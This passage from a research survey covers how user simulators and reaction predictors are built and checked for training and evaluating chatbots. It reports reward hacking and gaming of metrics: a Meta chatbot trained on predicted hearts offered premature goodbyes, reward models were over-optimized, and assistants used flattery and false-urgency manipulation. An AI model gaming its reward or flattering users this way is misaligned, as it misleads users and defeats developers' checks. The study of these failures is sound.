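The best-known result is harder to interpret. The same assistant solved 74.6% of maths and programming problems when the role-played GPT-4o presented them, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as the more realistic estimate. But the gap was much larger in maths than in programming. In programming, both simulators passed on just under 80% of the information in the problem, and the assistant's success rate was only 7 points lower with UserLM. In maths, where every piece of information was necessary, GPT-4o passed on 97% and UserLM 77%, and the success rate fell from 85% with GPT-4o to 46% with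 UserLM. Much of that drop may have come from problems that were impossible to solve from what UserLM wrote.

Real users leave things out too, but the experiment had no human group to show how often. The researchers also had to restrain UserLM by discarding messages of more than 25 words, blocking a few repetitive openings and stopping it from ending the conversation. A harder simulated user is not necessarily more realistic. When Phan and colleagues simulated users with small models that had not been trained for the role, the assistant did about 15 points worse than with real people.

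### Hidden thoughts, steady personas and difficult users

A model trained only on messages learns what people write but not why. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help preparing for a trip, gets a standard checklist, and politely asks for a more structured version. The person is an anxious first-time traveller who privately finds the list generic and is annoyed that it leaves out the conference they are going to. A simulator that doesn't model these thoughts could imitate the polite request perfectly and still get the next message wrong.

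Several groups have therefore trained simulators to reason before they write, in text the assistant never sees. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulated customers for businesses, separates a fixed persona from goals that change during the conversation. Before each reply, the model assesses the assistant's aim, updates levels of trust, emotion, patience and engagement, and plans its next move. Training used worked examples first and then RL, with rewards for staying in character, reasoning well and following its own plan.

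They also rewarded the simulator for resisting manipulation, and tested it on 220 conversations in which the assistant used tricks such as false urgency. On a measure of how easily the simulated user gave in, a general model of the same size scored 86.4 when it replied at once and 31.4 when it reasoned first. The trained simulator scored 14.1, so most of the improvement came from reasoning before replying. It is also doubtful that this resistance makes the simulator more realistic, since false urgency works on many real people. Cheng and colleagues' participants were easily swayed by flattery, and a simulated user that sees through every trick would be a poor test of whether an assistant had learned to flatter.

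Recorded conversations don't include the user's reasoning, so it has to come from another source. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a second model reads a person's earlier messages and actual reply, then makes up thoughts that could have led to that reply. In *HumanLM* (Wu et al., 2026), the simulator describes the user's state of mind before replying, and RL rewards descriptions that fit the person's actual reply. Both methods rely on guessing what people were thinking, and Jin and colleagues found that even leading models have difficulty doing this from a conversation.

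Jin and colleagues instead paid 1,058 participants to chat with an assistant about tasks of their own choosing and to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. They collected 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations. Phan and colleagues first trained MIMESIS on 21.2 million examples of users' messages, in the same way UserLM was trained, and then trained it on these notes.

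They also used the notes to find out how real users are difficult. A language model searched the conversations for uncooperative behaviour and sorted it into 13 kinds. The most common, at about 41% of cases, was judging a reply by a standard the user had never mentioned, followed by adding requirements after the assistant had made progress (13%) and not properly answering the assistant's questions (11%). Unstated standards matter particularly when an AI learns from user reactions, because the conversation may not contain the reason for a thumbs down.

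Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS to behave in these ways through RL in customer-service scenarios. Another model scored each conversation on whether the behaviour appeared (*e*), whether it came at a sensible point (*p*), how natural it seemed (*n*) and whether it fitted the facts of the scenario (*c*). The reward was

*r* = (2*e* + 1.5*p* + *n* + 0.5*c*) / 5,

which they halved if the simulated user described the behaviour instead of showing it. Showing the behaviour counts twice as much as seeming natural, so the formula leaves some room for caricature. Two-thirds of these scenarios also called for a difficult user. That is useful for exposing an assistant to trouble, but it doesn't tell a developer how often such users turn up in practice.

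Simulated users tend to drift out of character in long conversations. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this with an RL method in which a judge model scores each message from 0 to 1 for agreement with the persona, with earlier messages or with the persona's answers to questions, and the score serves as the reward. This produced considerably less inconsistency than prompting or ordinary fine-tuning. But self-contradiction is one of the 13 behaviours that Phan and colleagues found in real users and deliberately taught their simulator. A reward for consistency penalizes both a character who changes her mind and a model that drifts out of character, so a developer who wants realism has to distinguish between them.

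*ARGUS* (2026) solves the problem of losing track by bringing back the 2007 design's stack to store the user's agenda. A language model reads the conversation and the current agenda and decides which items to add or remove. The program then updates the agenda, and the model writes the user's reply from it. The model replaces the hand-written rules that once had to choose the agenda changes and word the replies.

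### Costs, consent and missing people

The simulators move the cost from designers' time to data and computing.

| Simulator | Conversations needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agenda | none | designers' time, for each kind of task |
| Trained agenda | 160 | labelling what each utterance does |
| Role-played model | none | computing for every message |
| UserLM (8 billion) | 343,951 | 227 hours on 4 graphics processors |
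| MIMESIS | 21.2 million examples, plus 2,155 annotated conversations | about 5 days on 32 more powerful processors, then RL |

Schatzmann and Young (2009) report in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* that their hand-written rules, which covered a fictitious town with 31 hotels, bars and restaurants, took several months to refine. A role-played simulator takes an afternoon to set up, but the developer pays to run a large model each time the simulated user speaks. If the simulated user also has to operate a website, as in some of Lu and colleagues' tests, the model must read the page before every click. Fine-tuned simulators cost more at the start, but they can be much smaller, which makes them cheaper to run over the many thousands of conversations that RL requires.

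These simulators also depend on real people's conversations. The users whose chats make up WildChat agreed to have them collected. Jin and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and told participants that they would remain anonymous and could withdraw at any time. Withdrawing means less once someone has trained a simulator on the data, because deleting a conversation doesn't remove what the model learned from it. A company could instead train on its own customers' messages, which would suit its product better than WildChat does, but customers who agreed to use a chatbot have not obviously agreed to let a model imitate them. UserLM, which Naous and colleagues released to the public, also writes messages that are hard to identify as machine-written. This could help someone flood a feedback system with fake users, as in the attacks that Hillel and colleagues studied.

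A fine-tuned simulator can only imitate the kinds of people in its data. UserLM learned from conversations in English, although the users came from 192 countries. Naous and colleagues note that non-native speakers may phrase requests quite differently from Americans, and that UserLM imitates a general audience instead of any particular group. They also advise developers to keep working with real experts in fields such as law and science. WildChat contains little information about its users, so a developer can't easily tell who is missing. Jin and colleagues did collect this information, and their participants were mostly degree-educated and aged 18 to 34.

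Long conversations are scarce too. WildChat's median conversation has two turns, and UserLM's training data averages about two user messages per conversation. Jin and colleagues' conversations are longer, with a median of eight turns, but each participant had only ten minutes per task. The harm that Ibrahim and colleagues measured developed over three weeks, and many of the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote about were in a mental health crisis. People in that state are probably less likely to join a paid study or let researchers publish their chats, so a simulator trained on these collections will have learned from very few of them.

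## Simulating users' ratings and reactions

A simulator that only writes users' messages does not provide the reward that the AI learns from. In early studies of learning from ratings, researchers chose tasks with a known score, such as how closely a machine's translation matches a person's, and gave the learner that exact score as if it were a user's rating. Real raters make mistakes, use coarse scales and disagree with one another, so researchers began adding these flaws to the simulated ratings.

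### Choices with errors in them

The standard formula for an unreliable choice comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If replies A and B are worth *V*_A and *V*_B to a user, then

P(user prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/*β*)).

The chance that the user prefers A to B depends only on the difference in value and on *β*, which sets how noisy the choices are. If A is worth one point more than B and *β* is 1, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. The table gives other cases.

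| A's advantage | *β* = 0.5 (careful user) | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 (careless user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 points | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 4 points | over 99.9% | 98% | 88% |

To simulate a user, a designer sets the values in the formula and has a program draw choices from it. Developers train a reward model by using the formula in reverse to find the values that make people's recorded choices most probable. Choices drawn from the same formula are therefore an easy test, because the simulated user's errors exactly match the pattern assumed in training the reward model.

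In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested whether a translation program could learn from quick user ratings. To simulate the ratings, they took an automatic score between 0 and 1 and rounded it to a few levels, added random error, or skewed it to imitate harsh and generous raters. They based these errors on real ratings.

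They based the size of the random error on 7,200 translated sentences, each rated out of 100 by several crowdworkers. The workers mostly agreed about very good and very bad translations. But individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 32 points for translations that averaged 50, compared with 6 or 7 for those that averaged 10 or 90. To skew the ratings, they raised the score to a power. With a power of 4, a very harsh rater gives 0.008 to a translation worth 0.3.

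Random error in the ratings reduced the program's improvement the most. With as much random error as human raters show, the program improved about 30% less than with exact scores. Rounding scores to six levels did not reduce the improvement, and even good-or-bad ratings helped. Harsh or generous raters made little difference unless they were extremely harsh, because they still gave better translations higher scores.

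Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated a teacher for walking robots and robot arms. The teacher compares two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. Besides the noisy choices of the formula, the researchers gave it four other habits, testing one at a time:

- picking the wrong clip 10% of the time
- giving more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning
- skipping the question when both clips are poor
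- calling a tie when the clips are almost equally good

A short-sighted teacher can prefer the worse of two clips. *B-Pref* simulates such a teacher by counting each step of a clip 0.9 times as much as the step after it. Suppose clip A earns one point per step for ten steps and then nothing for ten, while clip B earns nothing for ten steps and then half a point per step for ten. A earns 10 points and B only 5, but the teacher values them at 2.3 and 3.3 and picks B. A user who judges a long conversation by its last reply makes the same mistake.

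The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well when the teacher's answers were correct, but often poorly when some were wrong. Skips and ties didn't cause the same harm. On a harder task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the methods even did better with a teacher who sometimes skipped or declared a tie than with one who always chose correctly. Users who don't react may therefore cause less trouble than users who press the wrong button.

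Random errors also average out. With a standard deviation of 32 points, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by only about 3 points. But if most people rate flattery above honest criticism, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, averaging does not remove that shared preference, and more ratings only strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer. Apart from short-sightedness, the raters' faults in these two studies were random errors, changes of scale or refusals to choose, so simulated raters like these would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery.

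### Simulated annotators and over-optimization

Even ratings without any errors can mislead training, because the reward model has to learn from a limited number of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people, so that they could look up the "true" score of any reply. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. As an assistant earned more and more reward from one of the smaller models, its true score first rose and then fell. This is called over-optimization. When the assistant simply wrote many replies and the smaller model picked the best, the true gain followed the formula

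gain = *ad* − *bd*²,

where *d* measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the assistant's usual ones, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at *d* = *a*/2*b* and falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, so going twice as far as the best point loses the whole improvement. The reward model's own score keeps rising, so it gives a developer no sign that the best point has passed.

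A useful simulation has to reproduce this fall. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that whether it does depends on how reliable the simulated raters are. They built a simulator for comparing training methods without paying annotators every time. Its 13 simulated annotators, made from several language models with different instructions and examples, choose between two replies. Their choices matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did (66%). For training, the researchers also reversed a quarter of the choices at random.

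The researchers ran the main training methods once with simulated choices and once with human choices. Simulated judges then compared the first set of assistants with an older OpenAI model, and human judges did the same for the second set. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. That figure includes ready-made models such as GPT-4, for which only the judges differed. For the six assistants that the researchers had trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, because two adjacent assistants swapped places. Six is a small sample, but the method that ranked first in simulation also ranked first with people.

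Dubois and colleagues also tried a single GPT-4 annotator, which was much more consistent. In the table, inconsistency is how often one choice differs from the majority of three choices from the same source.

| Source of the choices | Inconsistency | Over-optimization? | Trained assistant's win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of choices reversed | 43% | yes | 43% |
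| One GPT-4 annotator | 10% | no | 50% |

The likely explanation is that noisy choices produce a less accurate reward model, which leaves more errors for training to exploit. A researcher who used GPT-4 as the only annotator would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it can with human feedback. Noise is not the only cause, since Gao and colleagues' assistants got worse even with labels that contained no random errors.

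Before any training on choices, the assistant won 44% of comparisons. The last column shows that training with the consistent annotator improved on this, but training with the realistic annotators did not. A developer who wants to know how learning from people might go wrong needs the realistic, noisy annotators. The consistent one is better for training an assistant to release, though still not as good as real people. These results all come from simple requests with a single reply.

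Simulated choices are cheap, at about $6 per thousand in *AlpacaFarm*, but buying more of them has limited value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(*K*, log *M*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance *d*. If *K* is the smaller of the two, the assistant has not moved far enough to use everything in the data. If log *M* is smaller, moving further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, with or without noise in the choices.

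### Meta's heart predictor

Meta's reaction model predicts users' heart reactions instead of annotators' choices between two replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When hearts made up ten percentage points more of a new user's first-day feedback measure, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

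The researchers first tested the reaction model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Given a reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. They then averaged its scores over the same 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but by a standard calculation the true correlation is probably at least 0.8. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the reaction model, together with other checks, to stop a release that users would like less.

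A correlation of 0.95 between averages is weak evidence that the reaction model is accurate on single replies, because most errors cancel out over 10,000 prompts. Training uses the model to choose between single replies to the same prompt, where they don't. The 85% is also an imperfect guide to how well the model makes these choices, since it compares replies from different conversations. Some of it may come from recognizing the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts. The model probably learned something about the replies themselves, though, because in a side experiment on public data, a model trained on separate good-or-bad labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than one trained on pairs. But Han and colleagues found the reaction model poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and expected it to improve only tone and style.

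None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. When the researchers trained two versions on them, the reaction model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Both rises were larger than the increases in live hearts (9.7% and 28%), but within the live test's margin of error. So the reaction model still predicted hearts reasonably well, but hearts had become a worse guide to quality. Helpfulness fell, and on prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, the share of violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% and 12.7% in the two versions, despite the separate safety reward.

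The farewells show what the assistant had learned. When a user greeted the chatbot partway through one conversation, the baseline version asked how they were, while the moderate version said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user said their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind, but the moderate version offered encouragement and a list of resources without asking. Han and colleagues recorded no visible reward hacking in the moderate version overall, though they say the first of these replies looked like it.

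Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where an early goodbye may matter more than after a factual question. The researchers suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high for helpfulness. They expect this would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in every reply.

### When training exploits the predictor

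In other cases the predicted reaction rises and the real one doesn't. Random error alone can't easily explain this. Suppose a reward model's score is the true value of a reply plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

points of true value. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. That is disappointing, but a higher score still means a better reply, and the true value never falls. Since it did fall in their experiments, the reward models must have been wrong in some more systematic way.

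*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains this by the range of behaviour in which the predictor works. Designers usually choose a measure because it goes with the true goal in ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But when the researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to raise average speed, journeys took longer than before. Average speed can rise if a few cars wait so that many others can drive fast.

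The same can happen with a reaction model. Ordinary versions of a chatbot behave similarly, so a model trained on past reactions can rank them well. But training a chatbot to score highly on the model favors whichever replies get the highest scores, including kinds that rarely occur in the data. Users have often reacted to one goodbye at the end of a conversation, but rarely to five in a row, so the reaction model has little basis for predicting how they would react to the fifth.

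One remedy is to penalize an assistant for behaving differently from its original version. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true goal, and that the penalty can be weaker when the predictor is better. They recommend penalizing unusual situations as well as unusual actions. For example, a conversation full of goodbyes is unusual, even though each goodbye may be a fairly ordinary reply.

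A predictor has failed in this way with live users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's chatbots with invented personalities, which people use on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' choices, rated version 12 above the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from users, when successful versions had scored between 50 and 65%. But in a seven-day live test, the measure of how many people used the chatbots barely changed (+0.05%), and those who did used them 2.9% less. There had been a warning in a second comparison, based on internal testers' conversations, which version 12 won only 43.7% of the time.

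The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aims for about 60%. The next three versions stayed below the limit, and engagement improved again. This is weak evidence that the limit helped, because there were only three versions and the team had also reduced the emojis that version 12 overused. Still, releasing the version with the highest predicted score would have been a mistake.

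Predictors also go out of date. One of the team's reward models, trained on choices collected up to late September 2024, picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on recorded conversations from its latest batch of data, but only 57.2% of the time on the October batch. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. A simulation that uses one fixed reward model through many updates may therefore be rewarding the assistant almost at random by the end.

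Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether users would continue within ten minutes. They found these signals too noisy for the main reward, and in the end used only two of them, predicted thumbs up and continuation, to select training examples. A signal can be too noisy for choosing between two replies and still be reliable when averaged over thousands, so this finding need not contradict Han and colleagues' confidence in hearts.

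### Simulated users that rate as they talk

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built a fine-tuned simulator that rates replies as well as writing messages. After each of the assistant's replies, their simulator first writes a "latent evaluation state", an assessment that the assistant doesn't see. It has five parts:

1. a private thought about the reply
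2. whether the reply followed the user's instructions (yes, no or partially)
3. a rating from 1 to 5
4. a reaction (critique, praise or neutral)
5. for critique or praise, a summary of two to five words

The simulator then writes the user's next message, based on the conversation and this assessment. In one example, the assistant misunderstands a user who wants help with a browser extension. The simulator rates the reply 2 and gives the reason "Misunderstood my setup", but its message only asks the assistant to try something different.

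The researchers started with 135,901 English conversations from WildChat, which contains no user ratings or private thoughts. They had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer these from each conversation, including the user's next message. This produced 238,636 assessments, about 14% critique, 1% praise and 85% neutral. These shares are close to those Peng and colleagues found in WildChat, but the ratings the simulator learned from are still Gemini's guesses about what users thought.

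The private thoughts cover only what a user could notice at a glance, such as the wrong format or an unanswered part of the question. The simulated users should therefore miss many of the factual errors that real users miss. This makes them better for predicting what real feedback would reward, but less useful for training an accurate assistant.

Naous and colleagues tested the simulator on 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on maths or on writing a document, then given an overall rating. The simulator rated every reply, and the researchers compared its average rating for each conversation with the person's. The table shows the rank correlations for three model sizes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

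| Parameters | Role-played simulator | Simulator trained with evaluation states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the difference for the largest could be due to chance. Agreement stayed at about 0.4 for trained models of every size. Gemini's guesses may limit agreement, or people's ratings may depend on things that don't appear in the conversation. These figures are well below Meta's 0.95, but predicting one person's rating of one conversation is much harder than predicting the average reaction to a version of a chatbot.

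The trained simulators were also somewhat too forgiving. On separate WildChat conversations, the 12-billion-parameter model complained at only 60% of the points where the real user had complained, though 93% of its complaints came at points where the user had also complained. A version that produced only the rating, without thoughts or reasons, matched users' complaints and inferred ratings better, but its messages were less realistic.

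The simulator's ratings can serve directly as a reward for training an assistant. The researchers trained a small assistant in three-turn conversations with the 4-billion-parameter simulator, then tested it on tasks with checklists of requirements. It met 41.4% of the requirements, up from 28.8% before training. When a separate, larger model judged the conversations instead, the assistant met 41.1%, so the simulator's ratings worked about as well and took less than half the computing. Training on a role-played simulator's ratings produced an assistant that met 40.5%, even though those ratings agreed less well with real people's. Gemini marked the checklists, so these results don't show which assistant people would prefer.

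## Checking simulated users against real people

A user simulator is valid if the conclusions a developer draws from it would also hold for real users. How closely simulated users must resemble real ones depends on the conclusion. If a developer is choosing between two versions of an assistant, the simulated users need to do better with whichever version real users do better with, even if they phrase everything differently. Simulated users must respond as people would at every step if the developer is using the conversations to train an assistant.

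### Two definitions of validity

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, gave each of these uses its own test. For evaluation, let *M*(*A*, *U*) be the score of assistant *A* with real users, such as the share who get what they came for, and *M*(*A*, *S*) its score with simulated users. The simulator is good enough if

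|*M*(*A*, *U*) − *M*(*A*, *S*)| ≤ *ε*,

where the developer chooses the tolerance *ε*. This asks for more than the right ranking. Suppose two assistants succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator puts them at 5% and 80%, another at 15% and 25%. Both rank the assistants correctly, but with a tolerance of 5 points only the simulator with the closer estimates passes.

To evaluate simulators used for training, Bernard and Balog compare the policies of simulated and real users. A user's policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, that determines what the user does next in a given situation. The best simulator for training is the one whose policy is most like that of real users. Nobody can observe a person's policy directly, so Bernard and Balog compare recorded dialogues with simulated ones, for example by how often users follow an answer with feedback or with a new question.

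A simulator can do well on one test and badly on the other. In one of Bernard and Balog's comparisons, the simulator that behaved more like the recorded users misjudged the assistant's success rate by 80 points, while a less lifelike one was off by 20. They used a formula to decide which dialogues had succeeded, and they call its weights somewhat arbitrary, so the example shows that the two tests can disagree but is little evidence of how often they do.

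In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2024) ultimately judge a simulator by how well it predicts a system's performance with real users. They also describe an easier check, which is to take two versions of a system, one already known to be better, and see whether simulated users do better with that one too. Another option is to judge a simulator by the assistant it trains, as Suh and colleagues did.

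### Messages that could pass for a person's

Messages are the easiest thing to compare. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations about maths and writing between 107 paid participants and nine assistants. Naous and colleagues tested their rating simulator on these conversations. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks. When it reasoned before each message but had no information about the person's habits, its messages averaged 90 words in maths and 124 in writing, compared with 16 and 33 for the human participants.

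Researchers usually have a language model judge how closely simulated users resemble real ones, because paying people to do it is expensive, but the judge then has to be checked too. Dou and colleagues showed a judge model one real and one simulated conversation and asked which was real. Ideally, the judge would be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) used GPT-5 to reconstruct the last user message in 998 WildChat conversations, and a judge scored the real and reconstructed messages separately for how much they sounded like a user. Real messages averaged 4.07 and reconstructed ones 2.94, with the largest difference in how the writer paced information.

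That judge can evidently tell the two kinds of message apart, but it might rely on features that no person would care about. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares a judge's choices with human labels on 100 pairs of simulated conversations. The choices matched the labels on 88% of pairs, but on only 80.5% of those where the judge's scores were one point apart. The test left out pairs that the judge had scored equally. Such a judge is better at separating good simulators from bad ones than at choosing between two of similar quality.

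### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the largest direct comparison of simulated users with real people. They used τ-bench (tau-bench), a standard set of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The customer, normally played by a language model, gets written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. The assistant can look up and change records, and at the end a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

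Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks with an assistant built on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same assistant. Four of these models were trained to simulate users or to sound human, and the rest were general models.

The comparison covers four aspects of behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives out information, how they ask for clarification and express doubt, and how they react when things go wrong. Each aspect combines several simple rates, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If a rate is *H* for people and *M* for the simulator, its Dice score is

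Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

Suppose 20% of human messages ask for clarification but 5% of simulated ones do. The Dice score is 100 × 2 × 5 / (5 + 20) = 40. Swapping the two figures also gives 40, so the score shows the size of a mismatch but not its direction. Averaging the Dice scores within each aspect gives *D*₁ to *D*₄.

Two more components cover outcomes and ratings. For outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the absolute difference between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level, and averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. The result is called the expected calibration error, or ECE. For ratings, they rescaled the answers to a questionnaire to run from 0 to 1 and took the average absolute difference between people's answers and the model's, called the mean absolute error,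 or MAE. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six components:

USI = [*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)] / 6.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the human groups with one another, which is a realistic ceiling. The table breaks down the scores for people and four of the simulators.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | UserLM | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
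|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 60.3 |

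Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 28th of 31 on the index, yet it predicted the assistant's success rates as closely as one group of people predicted another's. GPT-5.1 came fourth overall but was off by 17 points on average. This is the disagreement Bernard and Balog described, now with real customers. A developer who wants to forecast success rates would choose badly by going for the highest index. (With 31 simulators, whichever comes first on a single component probably owes something to luck.)

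Here too, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.1. UserLM, the simulator trained on real users' chats, also did worse than most general models, and sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think the simulators trained for the task had trouble following the detailed instructions. UserLM learned from one-line summaries of what people wanted, which prepared it poorly for a page of names, order numbers and conditions.

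### Customers who were too easy and too generous

People gave information in fragments. Asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating a user with the same task, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

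Simulated customers also helped the assistant get past its mistakes. When it pulled up the wrong flight booking, one person wrote only "Wrong reservation", twice. In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the assistant to add three bags to the one it had found.

Most of the general models therefore made the assistant look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and as many as 77.8% with one of these models. With the four specialized models, it completed fewer tasks than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialized models' poor understanding of the instructions, not to greater realism, and those models' low index scores fit that explanation.

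GPT-5.1 also gave ratings that were too high when it filled in the questionnaire for conversations that people had held. It overrated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and the assistant's overall performance by 18%. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Inflated ratings alone do little harm in training, as the translation experiments with simulated ratings showed. But here the error varies by question, so a reward built from these answers would give the wrong weight to sounding natural.

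The automatic check used to calculate the success rates often disagreed with people's judgments. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those it passed, people considered 33% failed or only partly successful. The check doesn't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal, and τ-bench has known errors in its tasks. The 63.6% and 77.8% therefore measure whether the database ended up as expected, which is only loosely related to customer satisfaction.

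The human data has flaws too. Participants played customers with someone else's problem, so they had less reason to get angry or give up. Zhou and colleagues also used a judge model to discard conversations in which the person appeared to have played the role badly or answered the questionnaire carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher would have kept. This filtering may have removed some of the difficult behaviour that real customers show, in which case the true gap between simulated and real users is larger than the measured one.

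The researchers tried to correct the simulator's faults by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only one prompt and one small model, so better instructions might still work.

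### The spread of behaviour across users

A Dice score compares averages, so it can miss differences between people. If half of all users write two words and the other half write forty, a simulator that always writes twenty-one gets a perfect length score, even though no real user writes that many.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared whole populations instead. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a new assistant. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, responded and gave background. The researchers converted these descriptions to points in space, with similar behaviour close together, and grouped the points into 500 clusters.

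Let *P*(*c*) be the share of real users in cluster *c* and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones. A simulator can go wrong by missing behaviour that is common among real users (low recall) or by inventing behaviour that is rare among them (low precision). The Jensen–Shannon divergence counts both. With *M*(*c*) as the average of the two shares, it is

JS = ½ Σ *P*(*c*) log[*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) log[*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)].

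It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |

In coding, even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from one another. In writing, they were about twenty times as far. UserLM did best in writing, but that result calls for caution because the model had trained on WildChat. In coding, Gemini failed to reproduce terse, businesslike or commanding users, and it generated unrealistic ones who were full of thanks, greetings and farewells.

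Some of the gap may be because the real users were talking to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a different, newer assistant. Real people might have behaved differently with that assistant too. The comparison among real users doesn't have this problem, so it is a slightly unfair standard for the simulated ones. The clusters seem meaningful. Given three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, 15 people picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

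Combining simulators that behave differently matched real users a little better. But many of the 24 simulators behaved alike, especially those from the same company. Approval of an assistant by five similar simulators is therefore not much better evidence than approval by one.

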